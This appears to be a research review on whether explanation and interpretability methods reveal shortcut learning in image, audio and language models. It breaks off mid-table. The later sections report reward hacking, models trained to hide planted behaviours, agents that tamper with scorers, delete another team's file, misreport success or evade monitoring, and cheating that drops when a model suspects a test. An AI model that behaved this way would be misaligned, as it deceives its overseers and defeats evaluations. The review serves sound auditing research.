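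The explanations helped somewhat even when people had no warning. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, the spurious model's median rating was one point lower than the normal model's, whereas people with no explanation rated the two equally. Training-point ranking lowered the ratings of both models, which suggests that it made people more doubtful in general more than it helped them detect the shortcut. A median of 3 is the middle of the scale, though, and would probably not stop anyone from using the model.

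### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human reader with a trained classifier. They worked with simple images of shapes and planted a small square, a stripe, or noise across the whole image. For each signal, the test has three steps:

1. Train 100 networks that rely on the signal and 100 that don't.
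2. Generate explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and train a classifier to predict which kind of network produced each explanation.
3. Test the classifier on explanations from the other 60 networks. Its accuracy is the explainer divergence score, and guessing would give 0.5.

The score estimates how far the two sets of explanations differ. For the best possible classifier, the average loss in bits would be

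1 − D_JS,

where D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets. It is 0 if they are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers seldom came close enough to this ideal, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead. The table gives the range over the three signals.

| Explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (integrated gradients) | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
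| Influential training examples | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

All the scores are above chance. For the three-dimensional scenes, the spurious networks could be identified from their heat maps at least 98% of the time, even when the image had no signal and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing obvious in these maps that a person could have used to identify the networks.

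They also criticise the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. In a toy example, a heat map of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, while an ideal map scored 1. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so the index probably depends heavily on how researchers scale the maps first. This is a good reason to give the user study more weight than the similarity figures.

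The two papers' findings are compatible, despite their opposing titles. Cardozo and colleagues agree that the information is often imperceptible to people. Using their classifier also requires more prior knowledge than a human inspector would have, because someone must first train many networks with the shortcut in question. In the main experiments, they trained and tested the classifier on the same signal. To find an unsuspected shortcut, it would have to recognise reliance on a signal that was not in its training.

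### Tests where the cue is in the input

Explanations are better at revealing a shortcut when every input contains the cue. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained classifiers to detect enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. They added a tag, thin bright lines or a slanted obstruction to between 0% and 100% of the positive images. As this share rose, the classifiers became less trustworthy, but their AUC on test images prepared in the same way rose to nearly 1.

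They measured how much of the added mark was among the 10% of pixels that an explanation highlighted most, and how much the explanation changed when they removed the mark. The five post-hoc methods included LIME, guided backpropagation and SHAP. SHAP hides groups of pixels in different combinations and gives each group credit according to how the score changes. The sixth, Attri-Net, is a classifier with a built-in explanation. It generates a map for each disease and diagnoses the disease from that map with logistic regression.

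SHAP and Attri-Net performed best. SHAP found tags extremely well but did worse on the bright lines, which don't fit neatly into its groups of pixels. In the published examples, only Attri-Net highlighted the lines recognisably. Guided backpropagation highlighted the marks about equally whether or not the training images had contained them. Adebayo and colleagues found similar false alarms.

Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net are suitable for finding reliance on spurious signals. But they scored only images whose diagnosis flipped when they added a mark. Anyone who can select those images already has the mark and knows that it matters. The study therefore shows which methods can locate a known cue, but it had no human readers, so it did not test whether anyone would notice an unknown one.

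In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on text classifiers. They inserted made-up words into film reviews and online comments and made those words determine the label. In the simplest version, a single word set the label, while in another it depended on the order of two words. In a summary with the same title, Filippova and Ebert (2022) give the example "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie", which is labelled negative because "zeroa" comes before "onea". A review with only one of the two words keeps its original label.

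The models trained on this data were at least 99.7% accurate on test sets where the made-up words determined every label. Models trained on the original data scored 50%, so the first group must have learned to rely on the made-up words. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by no more than 0.6 points on average, so ordinary testing would hardly have revealed the shortcut.

Bastings and colleagues then measured precision, the share of the planted words that a method ranked at the top. The table gives precision for the ordered pair in short film reviews, using the best settings in the main results. The LSTM and BERT are both language networks.

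| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length of the gradient vector) | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The best method for one network was the worst for the other. Small changes to a method also affected its precision. For integrated gradients on BERT, changing the blank starting point from the masking symbol to the padding symbol lowered precision from 0.71 to 0.14. Averaging the gradient's components instead of taking the vector's length lowered precision on BERT from nearly perfect to below 0.5. Another team had used the averaged version to look for single-word shortcuts and found only 12% to 13% of them.

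A developer using these methods needs to suspect only a type of shortcut, such as a telltale word or pair of words, and the ranking can identify the specific words. Nonsense words are easy to recognise as a fault, but ordinary words can be harder to judge. In an ordinary film review, four methods gave the word "eastwood" scores ranging from the highest to the lowest, so a developer would struggle to decide whether the name was a shortcut.

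These studies seem to conflict largely because they differed in whether the cue was in the input and who had to notice it. Their findings on individual methods do conflict. Guided backpropagation had the best known-signal score in Adebayo and colleagues' tests, while Sun and colleagues found that gradient-based methods performed poorly. The two studies used different images and measures, so neither ranking is a safe guide to a new model.

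### Watermarks that draw attention anyway

More basically, a highlighted cue may not reflect the model at all. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it didn't help distinguish them. The third had no watermarks.

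Only the first group of networks learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on test images with the same pattern of watermarks and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The second group scored 0.89 on both. If heat maps reflect what a network has learned, they should have highlighted the watermark much more strongly for the first group.

Clark and colleagues found that attribution methods hardly distinguished networks trained with informative watermarks from those trained with uninformative ones. They divided the average importance of the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. Across five attribution methods, this ratio was about 2 when the test image had a watermark and about 1 when it didn't, regardless of the training condition. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while the difference between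 informative and uninformative watermarks in training explained only 2% to 3%. The methods assigned the watermark the most importance in networks trained without watermarks.

An edge-detection filter, which involves no trained network, produced similar maps. Clark and colleagues also reversed the colour code so that dark pixels had the high values. The networks classified about as well as before, but two of the methods now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark.

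A repeat of the experiment used brightness as the shortcut, with photographs of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods gave brightness more importance in brighter images, whether or not it had been informative in training. The fifth, deconvolution, responded to changes in brightness only when the network had learned the shortcut. It had no such advantage with watermarks, so it may not work as well for other cues.

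These results change how the Clever Hans discovery can be interpreted. The photographer's tag was a real shortcut, but the heat map might have highlighted it even if the classifier had ignored it. A highlighted watermark isn't by itself evidence that the classifier relies on it, but it is a good reason to add the watermark to clean images and see whether the predictions change.

The study has some limits. A network trained with uninformative watermarks may still need to detect them to subtract them from the image of the animal. An explanation that highlights the watermarks would then be correct, though this can't explain the results for networks trained without watermarks. Clark and colleagues also used absolute values, which discard whether the watermark pushed the answer towards "dog" or "cat". Signed maps might have separated the networks better. They tested one type of network and used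 the methods' default settings.

### Comparing three models

Comparing models on the same images is one way to deal with features that attract attention in every model. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called OSCAR, which uses three networks: the one under test, a baseline trained on data balanced for an attribute such as sex, and one trained to predict that attribute. If the tested network uses sex as a shortcut, the parts of the image important to its output should match those important to the network that predicts sex.

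OSCAR divides each image into regions and ranks them by average importance. The median rank of each region over the test set gives one profile per network. A regression then removes whatever the baseline's profile can predict from the other two, leaving the residuals e_test and e_attribute. The main result is the partial correlation

ρ = corr(e_test, e_attribute).

A watermark that all three networks highlight equally should add little to ρ, because the regression removes it.

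Achara and colleagues tested this on blond hair and gender in photographs of celebrities, pleural effusion and sex on chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease and sex on brain scans. In the most biased sets of photographs and X-rays, the two rare combinations had 25 training images each and the two common ones had 4,975 each. The partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.97 for the biased networks, and it generally fell as the researchers rebalanced the data. A probe was much less informative. On the celebrity photographs, it could read gender almost as well from the balanced network (AUC 0.972) as from the biased one (AUC 0.982).

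Correlated maps don't prove that a network relies on a shortcut, so the researchers also intervened. They reduced the influence of the regions that OSCAR linked to gender and increased that of regions linked to hair colour. One network's accuracy on its worst group rose from 20.8% to 74.8%, while shuffled versions of the same adjustment left it at about 21%. On chest X-rays, the adjustment improved one network by about four points and worsened another by about one. The effects of sex may be too spread out in these images for such a correction to work.

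Like shortcut testing, OSCAR requires someone to suspect an attribute and record it for every image. But they don't need to know how the attribute appears in the image, or even be able to see it. That makes the method useful for X-rays and brain scans, where a network can detect a patient's sex from patterns that doctors don't recognise.

### Searching without a named suspect

Other methods look for the cue without needing a description of it. SpRAy is one, but Delzer and Bender found that it works poorly when the cue is complex or when few images break the usual link between cue and label. ACE, an automatic method related to TCAV, cuts images into segments and treats these as candidate concepts. When Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step, it isolated the tag in only 25% of images and was ineffective for the stripe and the blur. Slice discovery looks for groups of examples on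 which a model does badly. As *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out, this doesn't aim to show which feature the model used or where that feature was.

The most encouraging evidence that explanations can find an unsuspected shortcut comes from audio classifiers. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained classifiers on recordings in which one type of sound always came with another, such as applause with laughter. Their method doesn't need the second sound to be specified in advance. It silences short stretches of a recording to find which ones affect the prediction, and keeps the most important 10%. Six audio-language models describe what remains. A language model then looks for descriptions that recur within a class, and keeps those that at least three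 of the six models support.

Four of the five classifiers had learned the shortcut. For example, average recall for the one trained on liquid sounds with women's speech fell from 0.847 to 0.579 without the speech. The method named laughter, male speech and speaking in three of the four cases. In the fourth, it reported "continuous sound" where the cue was wind, though that label might still lead someone to listen to the recordings. The fifth classifier, trained on dogs and clocks, had not learned the shortcut, and the method did not report a clock for it.

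Only that last case checks for the problem Clark and colleagues found, where a striking cue attracts attention whether or not the model uses it. The other comparison models learned from recordings without laughter, and Bolaños and colleagues also explained them on recordings without laughter, so it could not have appeared in their results. Explaining those models on recordings with laughter would be a stronger test. The system also reported "beep" and "explosion" for ordinary applause, so a person still has to decide which descriptions are errors and which are shortcuts.

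The methods differ in what someone must know or have before they can reveal a shortcut:

| Method | What the user needs |
|---|---|
| Heat map | An input that contains the cue, explained for the class it favours |
| TCAV | The idea of the cue, and examples of it |
| Training-point ranking | A test input that contains the cue |
| Classifier that reads explanations | Many models that rely on the cue, and many that don't |
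| OSCAR | A suspected attribute recorded for every image, a roughly balanced training set, and aligned images |
| SpRAy | Enough inputs of each kind for their heat maps to form separate groups |
| Captioned audio explanations | Recordings that contain the cue, and models that can describe it |

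## Can a language model's internals reveal reward hacking?

A language model trained by reinforcement learning produces long transcripts of its writing and tool use, whereas an image classifier outputs only a label. Researchers can therefore look for a language model's shortcuts in its transcripts as well as in its activations.

### Repeated messages in a board game

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found a shortcut of this kind in a model trained on a mixed reward. They trained a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate by message and compete for territories called supply centres. The reward was a sum of several parts:

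- 1 point for each supply centre gained, and −1 for each one lost
- 0.2 points for each centre above the starting number
- 0.02 points for each message sent in a movement phase, and a penalty of 0.05 in the retreat and adjustment phases
- −0.1 for a badly formed tool command

Fifty messages therefore earned the agent one point, the same as gaining a centre, and repeating an old message earned as much as making a new proposal. The agent could also write notes to itself in a diary, but these earned nothing.

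To find out how the agent's behaviour changed, Yan and colleagues looked for features that became more or less active over the 25 training steps:

1. They pass the transcripts through Gemma 3, a separate language model, and use a published sparse autoencoder to turn its activations into about 262,000 features.
2. They keep the feature values for text that the agent wrote, and leave out its instructions and the game's replies.
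3. For each game, they reduce each feature to one number, such as its highest value, its average, or whether it was active at all.
4. They correlate that number with the training step. A feature that is rarely active in early games and often active in late ones gets a high correlation.
5. A language model names the highest-ranked features.

One of these features was active on duplicate messages, as expected given the bonus. While investigating it by hand, the researchers were surprised to find that the agent had also started writing duplicate diary entries, which another feature tracked. They counted the repetitions with a simple pattern-matching program, and the counts agreed with both features. Both kinds of repetition became more frequent late in training.

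A breakdown of the reward could have pointed to the messages but not the diary, because no part of the reward depended on diary entries. Yan and colleagues describe the diary habit as reward hacking that overflowed into a similar but unrewarded action, much as ChatGPT's goblins spread beyond the personality that was rewarded for them. The training algorithm, GRPO, may explain the overflow, because it gives each game a single advantage that applies to everything the agent wrote in that game. If the games with the most repeated messages also contained repeated diary entries, training would have reinforced both. Retraining without the message bonus would test this, but the researchers had only one successful run to study, and training had cost about $30,000.

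The features came from Gemma, not from the model that played the game, so they describe the text the agent produced rather than the computation behind it. The method can therefore be used on a model whose weights are secret, but it can only find habits that appear in the transcript.

The same features also gave an early sign that another training run was failing. This run and a successful one earned similar rewards until step 9, but from step 6 a feature for the command that ends a phase of the game became more active in the successful run and stayed flat in the failing one. Counting how often each agent used the command would probably have shown the same difference, but the feature helped the researchers see which command to count. They found the feature by comparing the runs afterwards.

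Yan and colleagues also tested whether such findings are useful. Three developers of the game environment rated how helpful each hypothesis about the agent's training seemed. Language models then tried to tell which of two short excerpts came from later in training, with and without a hypothesis to guide them, and 32 volunteers did the same afterward.

| Source of the hypothesis | Developers' rating (0–1) | Significantly helped a language model | Raised volunteers' accuracy |
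|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries by a language model | 0.90 | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |
| Groups of related features | 0.85 | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |
| Single features | 0.63 | 9 of 20 | |

The summaries seemed the most helpful but were the least useful for the task. They were at a disadvantage because they tended to describe strategy over a whole game, while the excerpts were only 250 tokens long. Some of the feature-based hypotheses also made people less accurate. One about foreign languages lowered accuracy by 28 points, partly because several pairs of excerpts contained no foreign language.

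### Turning activations into sentences

Researchers who want to read a model's activations usually have to choose a property to probe for or work through a long list of feature labels. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that generates a paragraph about each activation instead. The method was developed at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

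A natural language autoencoder consists of two networks, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a prompt asking it to describe an activation, with the activation h inserted where one of the words would be, and writes a description z. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²,

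where R(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with the negative of this error as its reward, so it becomes more likely to write descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the activation.

Without preparation, the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first train both networks on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. They measure success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. Training on the summaries brings this fraction to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 0.6–0.8.

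A description can allow good reconstruction and still be false or unreadable. Since the reward depends only on whether the reconstructor can use the text, the two networks could learn a code in which "Tuesday" stands for anger. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that starting from summaries and penalising drift is enough to keep the text readable. False details are harder to prevent. If a passage refers to a royal dynasty, the description may name a king the passage never mentions, and this may barely worsen the reconstruction because the topic is right. The researchers found that descriptions usually got the theme right even when the specifics were wrong, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens.

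Researchers can check a claim about the prompt by reading the prompt, but they need other evidence for a claim about what the model believes or plans. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken subtle and misleading cues as signs that the user was not a native English speaker. In one conversation that mentioned vodka, it still replied in Russian after the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They then found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had been left in the original language.

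Nobody had planted this shortcut. The unwanted behaviour was already visible, but the descriptions pointed to a cause that the training data then confirmed.

The researchers also tested whether editing a description could change the model's behavior. Partway through a rhyming couplet, the descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the references to rabbits to mice, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. At a high enough strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the change succeeded only about half the time. In a toy setting, the same technique altered which responses the model expected to earn a reward. During an audit of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, descriptions of training transcripts indicated unstated reasoning about how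 a grader would judge the answer. Such reasoning could distinguish a model that is solving a task from one that is trying to satisfy its grader, though a model can think about grading without cheating.

In a final test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its hidden objective was to do whatever reward models tend to score highly, a planted case of reward hacking. Agents that could read the descriptions found the root cause more often than agents with other tools, and could succeed even without access to the flawed model's training data. This is encouraging for outside inspectors, who seldom have that data, but the test covered only one model. Two larger collections of flawed models show how much such results can vary.

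### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 model organisms built from Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or secret loyalty to a country. The researchers trained some models to imitate transcripts in which an assistant showed the behaviour, and trained others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. The models often disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to. One method had the models imitate answers with the disclosure edited out, and a stricter one also penalised the original disclosures. Each of the 14 behaviours was trained with all four combinations of these methods, which gives 56 models.

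Claude Haiku 4.5 then acted as the investigator. It could always chat with the model and write the model's system prompt, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After producing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

Black-box tools need only the model's text. Prefilling supplies the start of the model's reply. Persona sampling has the model write the user's next message, and text completion removes the chat format and has the model continue a document. In scaffolded versions, another language model writes many varied prompts for the tool and returns all the results together. White-box tools read or change the model's activations.

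| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| Persona sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| The same three, without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best white-box tools were activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, and a form of steering based on prompts that had drawn out confessions. Sparse autoencoders, which had identified formatting features in reward models, helped little here. The logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer directly into predicted words, also helped little.

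The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the flaw into the model. The five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the flaw from documents and had the milder training against confession, but hardly changed it on models that had learned from transcripts. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the first group, but its advantage largely disappeared on transcript-trained models with the stricter training. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour may well reproduce part of one when asked to continue a text, whereas a model that learned to cheat from a reward has not been trained on any such description.

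While developing their tools, Sheshadri and colleagues also used a quick check of whether a tool's output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools produced such evidence but did not raise the agent's success rate, because the agent used them too little, could not separate the evidence from noise, or failed to infer the behaviour from evidence it saw. A more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 might have fewer of these problems, so the ranking of tools may change. Even so, testing only whether a method's output contains the answer does not establish that the method will help an investigator find it.

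Examining a model's internals would be most useful for detecting behaviour that appears rarely or looks like success. Flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion could be detected without special tools because the models showed them in ordinary conversation. Similarly, reading the outputs is enough to see that a model trained for brevity answers "1" to every problem.

### The same quirk from seven kinds of training

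AuditBench did not fully control for how strongly each model showed its behaviour, so some models may have been easier to audit because they showed it more often. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that difference. They trained 61 models of about a billion parameters each to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military.

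The researchers trained each quirk into models in seven ways. Six came after the model's normal training and used transcripts, documents or pairs of better and worse responses, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated training, changed part of the original developers' preference data, so the model learned the quirk along with everything else at that stage. The researchers adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often on relevant prompts, mostly to within six percentage points of the integrated version. On unrelated prompts, the models showed their quirks 0.14% of the time on average.

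The researchers applied four white-box methods: activation oracles, the logit lens, a refinement of it called the Jacobian lens, and steering. For steering, they averaged the difference in activations between the flawed model and the model it came from, then added multiples of that average to the flawed model's activations as it answered unrelated questions. If the quirk accounts for most of the difference, the answers drift towards the quirk's subject, such as cakes or submarines.

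How well each method worked depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the quirk into the model, even when the quirk was equally strong. No kind of training made detection consistently easiest across quirks, methods and base models, but integrated training often produced models that were harder to interpret. This effect was much larger when a fresh model learned the quirk through distillation, in which it imitates transcripts from a flawed model.

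Training a finished model on a single topic can shift its activations in much the same direction on every input, even those unrelated to the topic. Szablewski and colleagues cite earlier work in which amplifying this shift was often enough to expose the quirk the model had learned, though the method was less effective when unrelated data was mixed into the training. If a model learned a shortcut during its main training, the difference from the previous version would also include everything else it learned. Amplifying the shift also requires a copy of the earlier model, which usually only the developer has.

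The results show that a detection rate measured on one set of planted flaws is a poor guide to the rate on another, even when the flaw is the same. Because the models in this study are tiny by current standards, and a preference for Italian food is not much like cheating on a task, the results don't show that the four methods would fail on a large model that cheats.

### Building a better test case

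Developers who judge a model organism only by how reliably it shows the planted behaviour won't notice what else the training has damaged. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes three objectives: the model should show the behaviour when it is supposed to, keep the original model's general abilities, and produce reasoning and activations that look like the original's.

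For the first objective, they measure how often the model shows the behaviour with and without its trigger. A medical model meant to over-diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women should do so when the patient is a woman but not when the same case describes a man. Both tests are needed because a model that diagnosed arthritis in everyone would score perfectly if tested only on women.

They examined 80 models from an earlier collection called Pando, which follow hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original developers had trained them to answer with a single "yes" or "no". One model gave no explanation when asked to explain a decision, so an auditor who questions it would fail for a reason unrelated to how well it hides its rule. Across the collection, conversation quality was 85.7% of the original model's, and the score for natural reasoning was 46.7%. Retraining the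 models on pairs of better and worse responses recovered much of the loss. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had improved most, and changes in the validation scores explained about a quarter of the variation.

A similar pattern appeared in 19 models from the Model Organism Lottery. The logit lens did better on models with more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and better conversational ability (0.61). This result and the finding that realistic training makes quirks harder to read can both hold, because a model can be undamaged and still carry the obvious trace of narrow training, or be damaged in ways that hide the quirk. The logit lens uses the model's own output layer to turn activations into words, so it may give poor results on a model whose language has deteriorated. A badly made test case can therefore make a method look better or worse than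 it is. Both sets of results are correlations, and the second covers few models.

To balance the three objectives, Wang and colleagues train a model to show the behaviour and then average its weights with those of the original:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_trained.

With q = 1, the model keeps the full behaviour and all the damage, and with q = 0 it is the original model. A researcher can pick a value in between at which the model shows the behaviour often enough with little damage.

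The researchers used the method to build models with three clinical shortcuts: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman, choosing aggressive treatment because the patient is young, and prescribing a low dose because the patient is Asian. Averaging preserved abilities and natural output better than the other kinds of training. Again, an auditing agent's success at finding the bias varied with the validation scores. These shortcuts are more like something a real model might learn from its data than cake recipes are, but the researchers still chose them in advance and trained for them directly.

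### Planted flaws and flaws that arise in training

Unlike most planted behaviours, a reward hack can appear only in certain tasks. A model that flatters will do so in almost any conversation, but a model that has learned to edit the tests for its own code can do so only when there are tests to edit. AuditBench applies sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles to activations from 50 general-purpose prompts, and Szablewski and colleagues deliberately steered on prompts unrelated to the quirk. A model that edits tests may not represent test editing on such prompts, just as a classifier that relies on a hospital tag may produce an ordinary heat map for an untagged X-ray. An inspector would have to examine activations from tasks where the model can cheat, and would then also have a transcript of the cheating.

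*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026) describes how Anthropic took a model of the same class as Claude Opus and trained it with reinforcement learning on many of the company's production environments that were vulnerable to reward hacks. Anthropic considers this a plausible stand-in for a real training run without its usual efforts to prevent and detect hacking. This training taught the model to cheat, and its bad behaviour also spread beyond the tasks that had rewarded cheating.

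A model like this is a better test for a detector than one trained to imitate flawed transcripts. The researchers know which environments can be hacked, so they can sort its responses into cheating and honest work, but nobody decided how the model should represent cheating internally. The case is still artificial in one respect because the company chose to leave the vulnerabilities in. A model trained with the usual precautions would have been more likely to learn hacks that those precautions miss.

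### How often current models cheat

Detectors of reward hacking would have many cases to find. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reported cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models given cyber tests cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. So when AuditBench trains models not to confess, it imitates something real models do.

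The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It gives agents ordinary tasks and reports the share of runs in which they cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

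Gray Swan's front page lists the rates for the newest OpenAI and Google models. The other rates in the table come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same tests.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
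| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Reward hacking rates from different benchmarks are not comparable, because they depend on how tempting the shortcuts are. The earlier *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models tasks with opportunities to skip checks, infer answers from stray information or tamper with the evaluation. The models took these opportunities between 0% and 13.9% of the time.

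Rates in real use are lower than in many of these tests. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 sessions of people using coding agents for their own work. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. One agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it could not convert. Its written reasoning mentioned the deletion, so a reader of the full transcript could catch this without looking at activations. This method works only as long as models mention such actions in their reasoning.

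A low cheating rate in a test can also mean that the model recognised the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 on a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when a line added to the prompt said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The work covers a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The post also describes runs that first looked like false alarms by the grader, until closer inspection showed that Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers its solution used.

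Activations can provide evidence of whether a model suspects it is being tested, which a count of cheating cannot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions of activations to estimate how often Claude suspected a test without saying so. The descriptions indicated suspicion more often on evaluation transcripts than on real conversations, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. Nobody can directly observe what the model believed, but both differences are in the direction we would expect if the descriptions track its beliefs. An evaluator could use the same measurement to separate runs in which the model apparently suspected a test from the rest, and compare their cheating rates.

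## What happens when explanations are themselves rewarded?

Once an explanation reveals a shortcut, developers can retrain the model with a penalty for explanations that highlight the wrong thing. The explanation then becomes another training objective, which the model may be able to satisfy without working as the developers intended.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced the basic form of this penalty. Someone first marks the features of each training example that should not matter, such as the corner of an X-ray that holds the hospital's tag. Training then minimises

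task loss + λ · Σ (A · g)²,

where the sum runs over every feature of every example. A is 1 for a forbidden feature and 0 for any other, and g is the gradient of the model's log-probabilities with respect to that feature. Ross and colleagues choose λ so that the two terms are of similar size. They considered rewarding large gradients on the relevant features instead, but nobody knows in advance how large those should be.

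"Right for the Right Reasons" tested a penalty on input gradients using Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square reveals the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images, compared with 96% of test images when there were no squares. Penalising the gradients on the squares overcame the problem.

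A penalty rules out one solution but doesn't specify what the network should learn instead. In a toy data set from the same paper, two rules separate the classes equally well: the four corner pixels match, or three pixels in the top row all differ. The network always learned the corner rule. When Ross and colleagues penalised the corners, it switched to the top-row rule, and at intermediate settings it used both. If the top-row rule had also been a shortcut, the penalised network would still have relied on a shortcut.

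They also use this behaviour when nobody knows which features to forbid. They train a network, forbid the features with the largest gradients, train another, and repeat until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. An expert can then choose among several accurate networks that work in different ways.

### Learning from a user's corrections

Explanatory interactive learning puts a person in the training loop. Its main target, according to *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), is a correct prediction made for the wrong reason. Correcting labels can't help there, because the label is already right. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, describe the loop in four steps:

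1. Select an example, at random or because the model is unsure of it.
2. Show the user the model's prediction and an explanation, usually a heat map.
3. Obtain the user's corrections to both, for instance by having the user mark a region that should not matter.
4. Revise the model, by penalising the wrong regions, rewarding the right ones or adding corrected examples to the training data.

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues compared six such methods. On pictures of clothing with the same kind of grey square, ordinary training reached a test accuracy of 58.3%. The gradient penalty raised this to 89.4%, about the same as training without squares (89.1%). HINT reached only 58.2%. It rewards the network for highlighting the right region, such as a shirt, but a network can do this and still use the square.

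None of the six raised accuracy on ISIC19, a dataset of medical skin images. One penalised GradCAM, a heat map computed from a network's later layers. The share of the forbidden area that GradCAM highlighted fell from 35.2% to 0.9%, but accuracy stayed at 88.4%.

### One heat map corrected, another unchanged

*One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting, 2023) penalised one kind of explanation and then examined the network with others. The table shows the percentage of the forbidden area that each method highlighted on Decoy MNIST, with test accuracy in the last row.

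| | No penalty | Penalty on gradients | Penalty on GradCAM | Both penalties |
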